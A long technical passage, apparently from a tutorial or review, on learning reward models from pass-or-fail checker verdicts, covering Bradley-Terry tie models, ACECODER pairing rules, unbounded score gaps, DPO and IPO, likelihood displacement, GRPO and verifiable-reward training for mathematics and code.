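The first term comes from pairs in which both responses pass, and the second from pairs in which both fail. Glickman's tie term can match the first but not both, because it changes in only one direction as strength rises, whereas a checker's ties become more common at both low and high strength. Once ν depends on the level of the scores, adding a constant to all of them changes the predicted tie rate, so the per-prompt constant is no longer arbitrary. The model then requires each response's actual log-odds of passing, which a pointwise classifier estimates. A developer who wants to learn from a checker's ties can train a classifier on the individual verdicts.

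Using Davidson's model anyway can distort the scores. Chen and colleagues assume that equally good items tie half the time, which corresponds to ν = 2. A's winning probability is then σ((sA − sB)/2) squared, as if A had to win two independent Bradley-Terry comparisons at half the score gap. One win each counts as a tie. Fitting this model is equivalent to counting each tie as half a win, fitting Bradley-Terry and doubling the resulting gap. For the responses with pass probabilities of 0.98 and 0.95, the fitted gap is 0.12 instead of 0.95.

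Chen and colleagues found tie models useful in translation and summarisation. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. Adding tied pairs to the ordinary method made the output worse. Adding them with either tie model did not, and the trained model stayed closer to its starting point. In translation, however, each tied pair consisted of the two translations, out of 32 sampled, with the closest automatic quality scores. The tie models were intended for such near-equal items, so the result is little evidence about two solutions that happen to get the same verdict.

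### Fractions of tests passed

A test suite can report how many tests a program passes, as well as whether it passes them all. If one program passes nine of ten tests and another passes five, a developer can use them as a preference pair even though both are wrong by the strict standard. The developer then has to decide how large a difference should count as a preference.

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, sampled 16 programs for each coding question and recorded the fraction of tests that each passed. Write f for this fraction. Their rule makes program i the winner over program j if all three conditions hold:

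- fi > fj + 0.4
- fi > 0.8
- fj > 0

The rule requires a margin of 0.4 because a small difference in pass rate may not mean that one program is more accurate. Each question has about 16 tests on average, so a single test changes the pass rate by about 0.06. The second condition ensures that the winner is mostly right. The third excludes programs that fail every test, since Zeng and colleagues found that many of these had only a small syntax error or a missing package. The rule produced about 300,000 pairs from 46,618 questions, an average of 6.6 per question out of a possible 120 for 16 programs. Questions that yielded no pair went unused. Bradley-Terry reward models trained on these pairs improved program selection on coding benchmarks.

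The thresholds largely turn the fractions back into two classes. A winner must pass more than 80% of its tests, and a loser must pass less than 60%, because even a perfect program must lead by more than 40 percentage points. So no program can win one pair and lose another, and programs between 60% and 80% never appear. If every winner could be paired with every loser, the discordant-pair formula would apply, with "mostly right" in place of "pass". The formula is only approximate here because the required lead rules out some of those pairs. For example, a program that passes 85% of its tests can be paired only with losers that pass less than 45%.

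The rule also leaves the reward model to extrapolate in two important cases. It provides no comparison between a program that passes every test and one that fails a single test, although only the first may be correct, and no example of a program that fails every test. When Zeng and colleagues used test results directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, they were stricter and gave a reward of 1 only to programs that passed every test.

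### When an ordering can cycle

Ranking programs by the number of tests they pass can never produce a cycle, because counts, like scores, can be ordered from lowest to highest. Comparing two programs, A and B, test by test gives the same order, provided each test returns only pass or fail. Tests that both programs pass add equally to both counts, and tests that both fail add nothing, so A wins on more tests than B exactly when A passes more tests in total.

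The order is consistent, but the probabilities may still violate the cycle condition. Suppose a judge picks one of ten tests at random and records a winner if exactly one of the two programs passes it. A passes tests 1 to 8, B passes tests 1 to 5 and 9, and C passes tests 1, 2, 9 and 10.

| Pair | Tests only the first passes | Tests only the second passes | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 1 | 3 |
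| B and C | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A and C | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The cycle condition requires odds of 9 for A over C, but the actual odds are 3. The counts don't capture how the failures overlap.

Comparing programs by run time may not even give a consistent ranking. Suppose three correct programs take the following numbers of seconds on three tests, and the program that is faster on most tests wins each comparison.

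| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Program A is faster than B on tests 1 and 2, B is faster than C on tests 1 and 3, and C is faster than A on tests 2 and 3. No set of single scores, one per program, can reproduce this cycle. Comparing total run times would avoid the cycle by giving each program a single number, though here all three totals are 6 seconds. The cycle can arise even though speed sounds like a single property, because "faster on most tests" is a majority vote among three different rankings.

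Preferences based on the number of tests passed can also form a cycle if the scorer has to guess the counts. Suppose the scorer considers three counts equally likely for each program: 2, 4 or 9 for A, 1, 6 or 8 for B, and 3, 5 or 7 for C. If the counts are independent, A passes more tests than B, B more than C, and C more than A, each with probability 5/9. Each program has an expected count of 5. As in the rock-paper-scissors example, the best-fitting scores are equal and predict 0.5 for every pair, but here the error is only 1/18.

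*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a reward model that could represent this pattern. It predicts a probability for each of several ordered ratings, and the chance that one response is preferred to another is the chance that its rating is higher. Suppose the only ratings are pass and fail, and the model gives the winner probability a of passing and the loser probability b. The loss for the pair, −log[a(1 − b)], is then the sum of −log a for the winner and −log(1 − b) for the loser, which is the loss of a pointwise classifier.

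## What happens when the verdicts are certain

The Bradley-Terry model has no finite fit to labels from a checker that never makes a mistake. If the correct response wins every time, the model has to match a probability of 1, and the logistic curve reaches 1 only at an infinite score gap.

Finite best-fitting scores exist only if, however one splits the items into two groups, some member of each group beats some member of the other at least once. Ford described this general condition in 1957, and *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) restates it. A perfect checker's data always fail it, because when the passing responses form one group and the failing responses form the other, no failing response ever beats a passing one. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* uses the term "complete separation" for data in which some set of scores puts every winner above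 its loser.

The same thing happens with a reward model. Once the network ranks every training pair correctly, each doubling of its final linear layer's weights doubles every gap and lowers the loss. The gradient, whose size is σ(−gap), shrinks but never reaches zero.

| Score gap | Predicted chance that the winner wins | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
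| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

The gap therefore grows more and more slowly. If each training step changed the gap by a small fixed multiple of the gradient, reaching a gap of 5 would take about 18 times as many steps as reaching 2, and reaching 10 would take about 2,600 times as many.

Developers can stop the gap between two scores from growing by adding a penalty on large scores. For example, adding (c/2) × gap² to the loss puts the minimum where c × gap equals σ(−gap). For the same pair of responses, the best gap is then 1.6 for c = 0.1, 3.4 for c = 0.01 and 5.2 for c = 0.001. When the labels are certain, the size of a gap therefore depends mostly on how long training lasted and how strong the penalty was. The order of the two responses stays the same, which is enough for best-of-n selection.

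### Certain labels and an uncertain scorer

The scorer can remain uncertain even when the labels are certain. In the earlier example, a scorer gives responses pass probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, so the ideal gap is 1.386. The checker's verdict on each pair is final, but the response that looked worse wins in one out of five discordant pairs. If the scorer treats all such pairs alike, these exceptions keep the gap at 1.386. The gap can grow without limit only if the network learns to tell the training pairs apart, for instance by memorising them.

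Memorising does not help with new solutions. On new pairs of this kind, the average loss is 0.50 at the ideal gap, 0.69 at a gap of zero, 1.01 at a gap of 5 and 2.00 at a gap of 10. A scorer with a gap of 5 predicts a 99.3% chance of winning for responses that win 80% of the time, and its loss is higher than that of a coin flip. Gaps that grow without limit are therefore ordinary overfitting. A developer can detect it by holding back some pairs, and can then stop training earlier or divide all scores by the constant that minimises the loss on those pairs. Training for only one pass through the data, as is usual, also helps.

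Large gaps are not wrong in themselves. If the higher-scoring response wins 999 out of 1,000 new pairs, a gap of 6.9 is correct.

### Direct preference optimisation

Unbounded gaps have more serious consequences when the scores are tied to a language model's own probabilities, as they are in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual way of using a reward model. A developer trains a language model, called the policy, to produce high-scoring responses without moving far from a starting version, the reference policy. Training maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the reference's. The best policy has a simple form:

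policy(response) ∝ reference(response) × exp(score/β)

If A scores 1.386 higher than B, the ratio of A's probability to B's becomes 4 times its value under the reference model when β is 1, and about a million times that value when β is 0.1.

Solving the same equation for the score gives

score = β log[policy(response)/reference(response)] + per-prompt constant

The constant cancels within a pair, so Rafailov and colleagues could put this expression straight into the Bradley-Terry loss. Let h be the log of policy(winner)/reference(winner) minus the log of policy(loser)/reference(loser). The DPO loss for a pair is

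loss = −log σ(βh)

The language model now acts as its own scorer, so an infinite score gap means that the losing response has a probability of zero.

### The penalty that stops working

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that the KL penalty becomes ineffective when one response is always preferred to another. The Bradley-Terry model can fit such a preference only with an infinite score gap. The optimal policy contains exp(score gap/β), and an infinite gap divided by β is still infinite, so the loser's probability goes to zero however large β is. They add that human data have the same problem, because a response pair labeled only once has an observed win rate of 0 or 1, even if the true rate is 0.8.

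Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the winning probability itself in place of its log-odds. A probability can't exceed 1, so the target is finite. The loss for a pair is

loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

where τ is the strength of the penalty, as β is in DPO. Training stops pushing once h reaches 1/(2τ), and an h that is too large costs as much as one that is too small.

Suppose only two answers to the odd-numbers problem are possible, 400 and 361, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The table shows the probability of 400 under the optimal policy.

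| β or τ | DPO, 400 wins 80% of the time | DPO, 400 always wins | IPO, 400 always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | >0.999 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.51 |

In the third column the penalty has no effect. Azar and colleagues found the same when they trained small policies over three abstract actions for 18,000 steps. When the data ranked the actions in a consistent order, DPO put all the probability on the top action at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

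These results describe where training ends up if it runs for long enough, but language model training stops earlier. *GAW-PO* (2026) reports that standard DPO's average score over 11 benchmarks peaked at a β of around 0.02 and fell sharply at smaller values, so β clearly matters in practice. This is probably because β determines how far the policy has to move before the gradient fades. A score gap of 2 requires an h of 20 when β is 0.1, but 1,000 when β is 0.002. Azar and colleagues also mention early stopping as a partial remedy, and suggest that a separate reward model is safer than DPO because the reward model underfits. Its gaps stay finite, partly because of regularisation, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy.

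IPO's finite target is a drawback when the labels are right. With τ at 1, the policy still gives 38% of its probability to an answer that the checker has rejected. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target is also relative to the reference, so it must be large enough to overcome any bias the reference has toward the wrong answer. If the reference gives 361 nine times the probability of 400, the log-ratio starts at −2.2. A τ of 1 raises it by only 0.5, so the policy still favours the wrong answer. To favour the right one, τ must be below about 0.23.

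### How the right answer can lose probability

Both losses depend on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, not on either probability alone. Suppose a right solution and a wrong one each start at 0.10, and training lowers the right one to 0.05 and the wrong one to 0.001. The ratio rises from 1 to 50, so with β at 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.517, although the right solution is now half as likely. The loss would be the same if the right solution had ended at 0.50 and the wrong one at 0.01. In the first case, about 0.15 of the probability has moved to responses outside the pair, and the loss does not depend on which responses gained it.

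That explains why the right solution's probability can fall, but not why it does. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the current policy implies. A right solution's true chance of beating a wrong one is 1, so its probability should always rise. It would if training could adjust each response separately, but all responses share the network's weights, so lowering one solution's probability also changes the probabilities of others that the network represents similarly.

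In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall "likelihood displacement" and show that it can occur with just one prompt and two one-word responses. In their experiments, the preferred word's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 at its lowest point. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. IPO gave similar results. Razin and colleagues then sorted pairs from a general preference dataset by how similar the network's internal representations of the two responses were. The more similar the representations, the more the preferred response's probability fell, while in the least similar pairs it rose.

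Mathematical solutions are likely to have this problem, since a wrong solution often repeats most of a right one. An identical opening is harmless because its probability appears in both halves of the ratio and cancels. The problem arises after the first difference, where the two solutions may continue with nearly the same text, but training raises the probability of one continuation and lowers the probability of the other.

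*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a further cause, the "squeezing effect", in which pushing down text that is already improbable moves probability towards the model's most likely output. Suppose that at some point in a wrong solution the most likely next token has a probability of 0.70, another has 0.05, the penalised one has 0.001 and the rest is spread thinly over many tokens. Lowering the penalised token's log-probability raises the other tokens' raw scores in proportion to their current probabilities. A step that raises the first token's score by 0.70 raises the second's by only 0.05. The first token's probability then rises to about 0.82, while the second's falls to about 0.03 even though it was not penalised directly.

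A different explanation starts from the fact that the average of log(policy/reference), over responses drawn from the reference, is minus a KL divergence and so can't be positive. *MaPPO* (2025) credits a later paper by Rafailov and colleagues with the conclusion that DPO inevitably lowers the chosen response's likelihood. This seems too strong for checker data, where the average also includes the losing responses. If the probabilities of two answers go from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the average log-ratio is −0.51, but the winner's log-ratio is +0.59. The argument works better when the reference has already had supervised training on the winning responses, so that they are typical of its output.

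### Experiments on mathematical solutions

Pal and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Smaug* (2024). They found that DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses, especially when the two responses are similar, according to a summary in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025). To prevent this, Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty term to the loss. In a toy test in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), plain DPO drove the probabilities of both responses to zero, while DPO-Positive kept the preferred response's probability steady.

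Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, ran the experiment that bears most directly on single-axis tasks. For each training problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they sampled 30 solutions from Llama-2-70B-Chat and compared the final answers with the known ones. They then made ten pairs per problem, each with a right solution as the winner and a wrong one as the loser, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They trained one model with plain DPO and another with an extra term that rewards a high probability for the winner:

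loss = DPO loss − α log policy(winner)/length

The extra term depends on the winner's probability itself, so it penalises halving that probability. The comparison was repeated on the harder competition problems of MATH. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 |
| Supervised training on the right solutions only | 65.2 | 16.8 |
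| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO with the extra term | 73.1 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, the log-probability of correct solutions fell during plain DPO and rose with the extra term. On MATH, it barely rose under plain DPO. Starting DPO from a model already trained on the correct solutions did not help: accuracy was 60.3% on GSM8K and 10.5% on MATH. Further rounds with the extra term, each on newly sampled solutions, raised accuracy to 81.6% on GSM8K and 20.8% on MATH.

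The extra term helped here, but the experiment doesn't establish that the falling probability held plain DPO back. Plain DPO improved GSM8K accuracy by six points even as the correct solutions in its training data became less likely. Many solutions lead to the same answer, so the probability of a correct answer can rise while the probability of one correct solution falls.

Later results on the remedy are mixed. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that adding the same kind of term to repeated rounds of DPO lowered performance on mathematics, and attributed this to a collapse in the variety of the model's outputs. Evidence for the fall itself is more consistent. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found it with pairs of correct and incorrect programs, even after supervised training, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*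 (2026) still describes it as a critical issue for DPO and related methods.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found a milder version of this effect outside DPO. They studied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt, makes those with above-average rewards more likely and makes the others less likely. They took one training step at a time on problems where eight samples included both right and wrong responses, and measured how the log-likelihood of the right ones changed. For some problems it hardly rose or even fell, typically when the wrong responses were nearly right or gave the right answer in the wrong format. Ignoring the wrong responses made the likelihood of the right ones rise much more, but lowered the model's average performance in mathematics by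 1.3% compared with ordinary GRPO.

### When pushing wrong answers towards zero is right

A simple reply to all of this is that if the labels are right, a wrong answer should have a probability of zero, so the loss should keep pushing it there. This reply is conclusive when there are only two possible answers, because any probability 361 loses goes to 400. With longer solutions, whether the reply holds depends on where the lost probability goes.

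The best evidence for the reply comes from Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models on the 7,500 MATH training problems only by making wrong responses less likely. The results often matched or beat those of standard reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy on MATH was 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO. Training only on right responses did not improve that model. Zhu and colleagues argue that the probability taken from wrong steps goes to alternatives that were already fairly likely under the model, and in these models many of those were correct. They describe the method as refining existing knowledge rather than teaching new behaviour, so it should work less well where the model's next most likely answers are also wrong.

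Their wrong responses also came from the model as it trained. A token with a probability of 0.001 rarely turns up in such samples, so training rarely penalises it. DPO on a fixed set of pairs, however, keeps penalising the same wrong solution, even one that the policy would almost never produce, until the score gap is large enough for the gradient to fade. Deng and colleagues' results with GRPO show that fresh samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) identifies the worst case as a low-probability wrong response that closely resembles a right one.

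But leaving out every near miss would be a poor solution. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that nearly right answers provide a much stronger learning signal than random wrong ones. Deng and colleagues instead kept the near misses and reduced the penalty on the tokens that most lowered the probability of correct solutions. This improved mathematics results for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

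## What the score can and cannot be used for

A reward model that stays separate from the policy can be used in several ways, which require different things of its scores. Picking the best of several responses to a prompt only requires scores that rank them correctly. Deciding whether any of them is correct requires an absolute level, which comparisons within a prompt can't provide. Reinforcement learning depends on the spacing between scores but not on their absolute level.

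### Choosing among candidates

In best-of-n selection, a developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This only requires that better responses get higher scores, which Sun and colleagues call order consistency. Cubing every score would preserve the order, so the developer would keep the same response.

Developers can't observe the true order, only labels, some of which may be wrong. Sun and colleagues therefore prove a bound on how often a model that agrees with the labels also agrees with the true order. The bound is loose. Even if annotators are right 98% of the time on every pair, it guarantees the correct order in at most about 72% of pairs for a model that disagrees with 0.5% of the labels. If a checker makes no mistakes, its labels match the true order, so the same model gets 99.5% of pairs right and no bound is needed.

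When responses either pass or fail, best-of-n requires even less than order consistency, since any passing response will do. Suppose 4 of 16 candidates are right, which gives 48 pairs of one right and one wrong candidate. A scorer that ranks one right candidate first and the other three last orders only 12 of those pairs correctly, but it still selects a right answer. If a scorer instead ranks one wrong candidate first, followed by all four right ones, it selects a wrong answer despite ordering 44 pairs correctly. Pairwise accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to best-of-n results, especially when n is large and a single overrated response can win.

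### Classifiers in place of Bradley-Terry

If only the order of responses matters, the Bradley-Terry loss is one of several options. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each pair, labeling the winner 1 and the loser 0, training an ordinary classifier on the single responses, and using its log-odds as the score. The classifier estimates a response's chance of beating a random opponent rather than a particular one. Responses to the same prompt are compared against the same pool of opponents, so the better response has the higher chance of winning and the scores preserve the order.

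Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in over 12,000 runs. They varied these things:

- six base language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning)
- two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness
- three ways of sampling the responses to compare
- six levels of label noise and four amounts of data
- three reward models (a Bradley-Terry network, a classifier with the same network design, and a classifier built from decision trees)
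- five random seeds

Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model to simulate the annotator and supply the "true" rewards. The simulated annotator made more mistakes on pairs with similar rewards, and its overall error rate ranged from 5% to 38%. Each trained model then chose the response it scored highest out of 500 for every test prompt, and Sun and colleagues measured how much this choice improved the true reward.

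At the default noise level, the classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model, and this held as the number of labelled pairs rose from 5,000 to 40,000. Their performance also fell less as the share of wrong labels grew. But when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, the Bradley-Terry model did better.

A good checker belongs in that low-noise range, so the result slightly favours Bradley-Terry for mathematics and code. The evidence is indirect because the experiment used chat requests with a continuous reward, and its small reward models took fixed embeddings (lists of numbers summarising a text) from Gemma 2B as input. Developers usually train the whole language model, and a checker's mistakes need not cluster on close pairs.

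### What the per-prompt constant hides

The constant that cancels out of best-of-n selection matters for judging whether the selected response is good. For example, two problems might each have three candidates, with the odds of passing on the hard problem a hundredth of those on the easy one.

| Candidate | Pass probability, easy problem | Pass probability, hard problem | Possible score on both |
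|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.038 | 1.386 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.0025 | −1.386 |

The gaps in log-odds are the same for both problems, so a Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs within each problem can give both sets the same scores and fit perfectly. Best-of-n then picks A, the candidate most likely to be right, in both sets. But A is right 80% of the time on the easy problem and less than 4% of the time on the hard one. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one candidate is right is 92% for the easy problem and 5% for the hard one.

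A developer can't use these scores to detect that every candidate is wrong, or to decide which problems need more samples, which ones to pass to a person, or when a system should decline to answer. A rule such as "accept any response that scores above 1" has no fixed meaning, because a score of 1 can correspond to a different pass probability on each problem.

The overall level of a trained network's scores for a prompt may happen to track the prompt's difficulty, but the loss does not train it to do so. A penalty on large scores can even weaken any such link. For a given gap between two scores, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal and opposite, so the penalty centres each pair on zero whether the problem is easy or hard.

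A pointwise classifier avoids this by learning from absolute verdicts. In the table, its target scores for A would be 1.386 on the easy problem and −3.22 on the hard one. The level of its scores depends on how often responses pass in the training data, so the developer has to preserve those frequencies or correct for changing them. Training on the responses in a set of discordant pairs doesn't preserve them, because every pair contributes one right and one wrong response, and so every problem appears to have a 50% pass rate. This multiplies each response's estimated odds of passing by 9 on a problem with a true pass rate of 10% and divides them by 9 on a problem with a true pass rate of 90%. The classifier then loses the same information about difficulty as the Bradley-Terry model. To keep that information, a developer should train on all the verdicts, including those from problems where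 every response passed or failed.

How a score can be used also depends on how the classifier's outputs are combined. Lambert describes outcome reward models that estimate, at every token, the chance that the solution ends in a correct answer. Developers can take the mean, minimum or product of these estimates to get one score per response. The product is a poor measure of confidence because it shrinks as the response gets longer. For example, 300 estimates of 0.99 multiply to about 0.05.

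### Pairs from different prompts

Another way to recover the level is to compare responses to different problems, such as a right answer to an algebra question and a wrong answer to a geometry question. The pass-or-fail derivation also covers these pairs, and its assumption that verdicts are independent is more plausible for them because answers to different questions can't contradict each other.

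Suppose the scores for the algebra problem are too high by c₁ and those for the geometry problem by c₂. Comparing responses to the same problem can't reveal either error, but the score gap between an algebra response and a geometry response is wrong by c₁ − c₂. Fitting pairs that span the two problems therefore forces the constants to be equal. Once enough pairs link all the problems, a single constant remains for the whole dataset. A developer can set it by grading a sample of responses and choosing the value that makes the average predicted pass probability match the observed pass rate. The pairs have to come from the pool of responses as it stands, because balancing right and wrong responses within each problem first would remove the difference in difficulty.

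Sun and colleagues found that training on pairs of responses to different prompts also improved best-of-n selection, which compares responses to the same prompt and so doesn't need a common level across prompts. They attribute this to larger differences between the paired responses. Their simulated annotator mislabels pairs more often when the rewards are close, as they tend to be for two responses to the same prompt. In one calculation with normally distributed rewards, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, or 84.3% if the variance of the rewards is ten times as large.

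To test the explanation, the researchers scored ten responses per prompt and built pairs from either the two middle-scoring responses or the best and worst. Pairing responses from different prompts instead helped greatly compared with using the middle pairs. It made less difference compared with using the best and worst pairs, and did no evident harm. Random pairs from one prompt were about as close in reward as the middle pairs.

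Most of this benefit should disappear with an exact checker, which labels a nearly correct answer as reliably as an obviously wrong one. Mixing prompts has a different advantage there, because it can draw winners from problems that every sampled response solved and losers from problems that none solved.

Comparing responses across prompts adds many pairs that are too easy. Suppose one problem has a pass rate of 90% and another has 10%, and we draw one response to each. Only the response to the easy problem passes in 81% of draws, and only the response to the hard problem passes in 1%. A scorer that uses only the question would correctly order 98.8% of the pairs in which exactly one response passes, but it would be useless for best-of-n. A developer who mixes prompts should therefore still measure accuracy within each prompt.

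### Rewards for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a constant added to all the scores for a prompt has no effect on the average update, because probabilities sum to 1 and can't all rise together. It does add noise to individual updates. GRPO, the group-based method from the previous section, removes that noise too. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) gives the standard formula for the weight of each response:

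advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

The per-prompt constant appears in both the reward and the group mean, so it cancels when the mean is subtracted. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels most of the effect of multiplying all the scores by the same number. In methods that skip this division, doubling the scores doubles the updates and halves the relative weight of any KL penalty. Lambert notes that some developers normalise over a whole batch of prompts instead, which gives prompts with widely spread scores more influence than prompts with closely spaced scores.

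The spacing of the scores still matters after the division, so order consistency is no longer enough. The table compares the advantages in a group of three responses when the reward is the log-odds of passing and when it is the pass probability.

| Pass probability | Advantage with log-odds | Advantage with probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.36 | 1.18 |
| 0.6 | −0.34 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | −1.02 | −1.27 |

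Pass probability and log-odds rank the responses identically, but as rewards they push the middle response in opposite directions. Its pass probability of 0.6 is above the group's average of 0.57, so training should make it slightly more likely if the aim is to pass more often. The log-odds reward makes it less likely, because the top response's log-odds are large enough to pull the mean above the middle response's. Converting log-odds to probabilities would fix this. The conversion is straightforward with a pointwise classifier but impossible with Bradley-Terry scores learned from within-prompt pairs alone, because it requires a per-prompt constant that those pairs don't determine.

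Dividing by the standard deviation also causes a problem when every response is wrong. A checker gives all of them zero reward, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that implementations typically mask or skip such a prompt. But learned scores are almost never exactly equal. Two wrong answers with scores of 0.01 and 0 get advantages of about +1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 5 and 0, so training pushes the policy just as strongly towards the answer with the slightly higher score.

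### Average log-odds and the pass rate

The same mismatch arises between problems. Suppose a policy has a pass probability of 0.6 on each of two problems, and further training raises it to 0.999 on one and lowers it to 0.1 on the other. The average log-odds rise from 0.405 to 2.355, which is a large improvement if the training objective is a high average score, but the average pass rate falls from 0.6 to 0.55.

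Log-odds produce this result because they rise steeply as the pass rate approaches 1. Increasing the pass rate from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of less than one percentage point, adds 2.3 to the score, which is more than increasing it from 0.1 to 0.5 adds.

The conflict disappears if the policy's response to each problem can be chosen freely. The response with the highest log-odds of passing also has the highest pass probability, so picking it for every problem maximises both averages. Lowering the pass rate on one problem to raise it on another is only necessary when a change to the shared weights affects both. A KL penalty alone doesn't restore the conflict. The ideal policy under the penalty shifts probability towards higher-scoring responses on each problem separately, so if the scores are accurate, no problem's pass rate falls.

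Training directly on the checker's verdicts still involves a related choice of scale. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular algorithms maximise the average of some increasing function of each problem's pass rate p. The function depends on how the algorithm weights right and wrong responses. Here p is how often the policy solves a problem, not a scorer's estimate for one response, but the two-problem example works in the same way.

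| Algorithm | Function of p | Average at 0.6 and 0.6 | Average at 0.999 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method | p | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| Training on sampled right answers only | approximately log p | −0.511 | −1.152 |
| GRPO | approximately 2 arcsin √p | 1.772 | 1.861 |
| GRPO, dividing by the variance instead | approximately log-odds of p | 0.405 | 2.355 |

In its idealised form, GRPO also favours the outcome with the lower pass rate, though much less strongly than log-odds do. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. They add that if the policy is expressive enough, the choice does not change the final optimum, since every function is highest when the policy puts all its probability on correct answers to every problem. The choice may still affect the path training takes to that optimum, and they consider the practical effects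 hard to predict when there are many problems.

### Training on the verdict itself

If a checker can grade the training problems, a developer can skip the reward model and use pass or fail as the reward. Lambert and his colleagues named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when they introduced the Tülu 3 models. The policy samples several answers to each problem, the checker grades them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. For mathematics, *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a binary reward based on the final answer. For code, the usual check is a set of unit tests, with a reward of 1 if all pass, though some developers give partial credit.

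The verdict avoids most of the difficulties above. A reward of 0 means the same thing on every problem, no answer ranks above the others when all are wrong, and the average reward is the pass rate. According to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's book, most RLVR setups use no learned reward model. The book credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 as the first models to use this kind of training successfully, and lists more than twenty technical reports on reasoning models from 2025.

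Over-optimisation is the main reason to prefer a final-answer checker to a learned score. A policy trained long enough against a learned score may find responses that score well for reasons unrelated to correctness. A checker still marks answers correctly on the hundredth attempt at the same problem, which matters because RLVR may make hundreds or thousands of passes over its training problems, according to Lambert. Many developers have also dropped the KL penalty, partly because a checker's reward is harder to exploit.

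Some developers add a learned score to the verdict, and the scale of the score then matters. If the reward is the verdict plus half the score, a wrong answer that scores more than 2 points above a right one gets the higher reward. Every right answer stays ahead only if the score's weight times the largest possible score gap is less than 1, the difference between a right and a wrong verdict.

RLVR still works only if the policy sometimes succeeds. A group of eight responses contains both right and wrong answers 83% of the time if the pass rate is 20%, but only 15% of the time if it is 2%. Many developers therefore select problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Davis and Recht point out that refining the algorithm doesn't help if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

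### Where a learned score is still useful

The checker for a mathematics problem usually needs the correct answer, which is available for training problems but not for a new question from a user. A score learned from the checker's verdicts needs only the question and the response, so a developer can use it for best-of-n sampling on new problems.

Majority voting, which samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer, is an alternative to selection by a learned score and takes less compute. Lambert says the developers of DeepSeek R1 and Phi-4 used voting, whereas selection by a trained scoring model had not become common in open, documented recipes for reasoning models as of 2026. He cites DeepSeek-GRM and Anthropic's announcement of Claude 4 as exceptions. Voting can't pick out a right answer that appears in only a few samples, and it is awkward for code because two correct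 programs rarely have the same text. A learned score can handle both cases if it is accurate enough.

For code, tests may exist but be too slow to run on every candidate. Suppose 10 out of 100 programs are right and there is time to test only five. Five programs picked at random include a right one 42% of the time. If we use a learned score to pick five programs that each have a 40% chance of being right, and their test results are independent, the chance of including a right one is 92%. The score only needs to rank programs for the same prompt well. The tests still decide which program to accept, so a scoring mistake wastes test time but doesn't let a wrong program through.

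Some code can't be run because it depends on a private database, unusual hardware or a library that no longer installs. The developer then has to train the reward model on programs that do run and apply it to ones that don't. The model's accuracy on held-out runnable programs may not carry over to the others, because the two groups can differ in ways that matter, such as how they call the missing database.

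## Evidence from mathematics

On new problems, majority voting is the baseline for a learned score. Experiments can measure how well the score performs on these problems and whether the Bradley-Terry loss is a good way to learn it.

### AceMath

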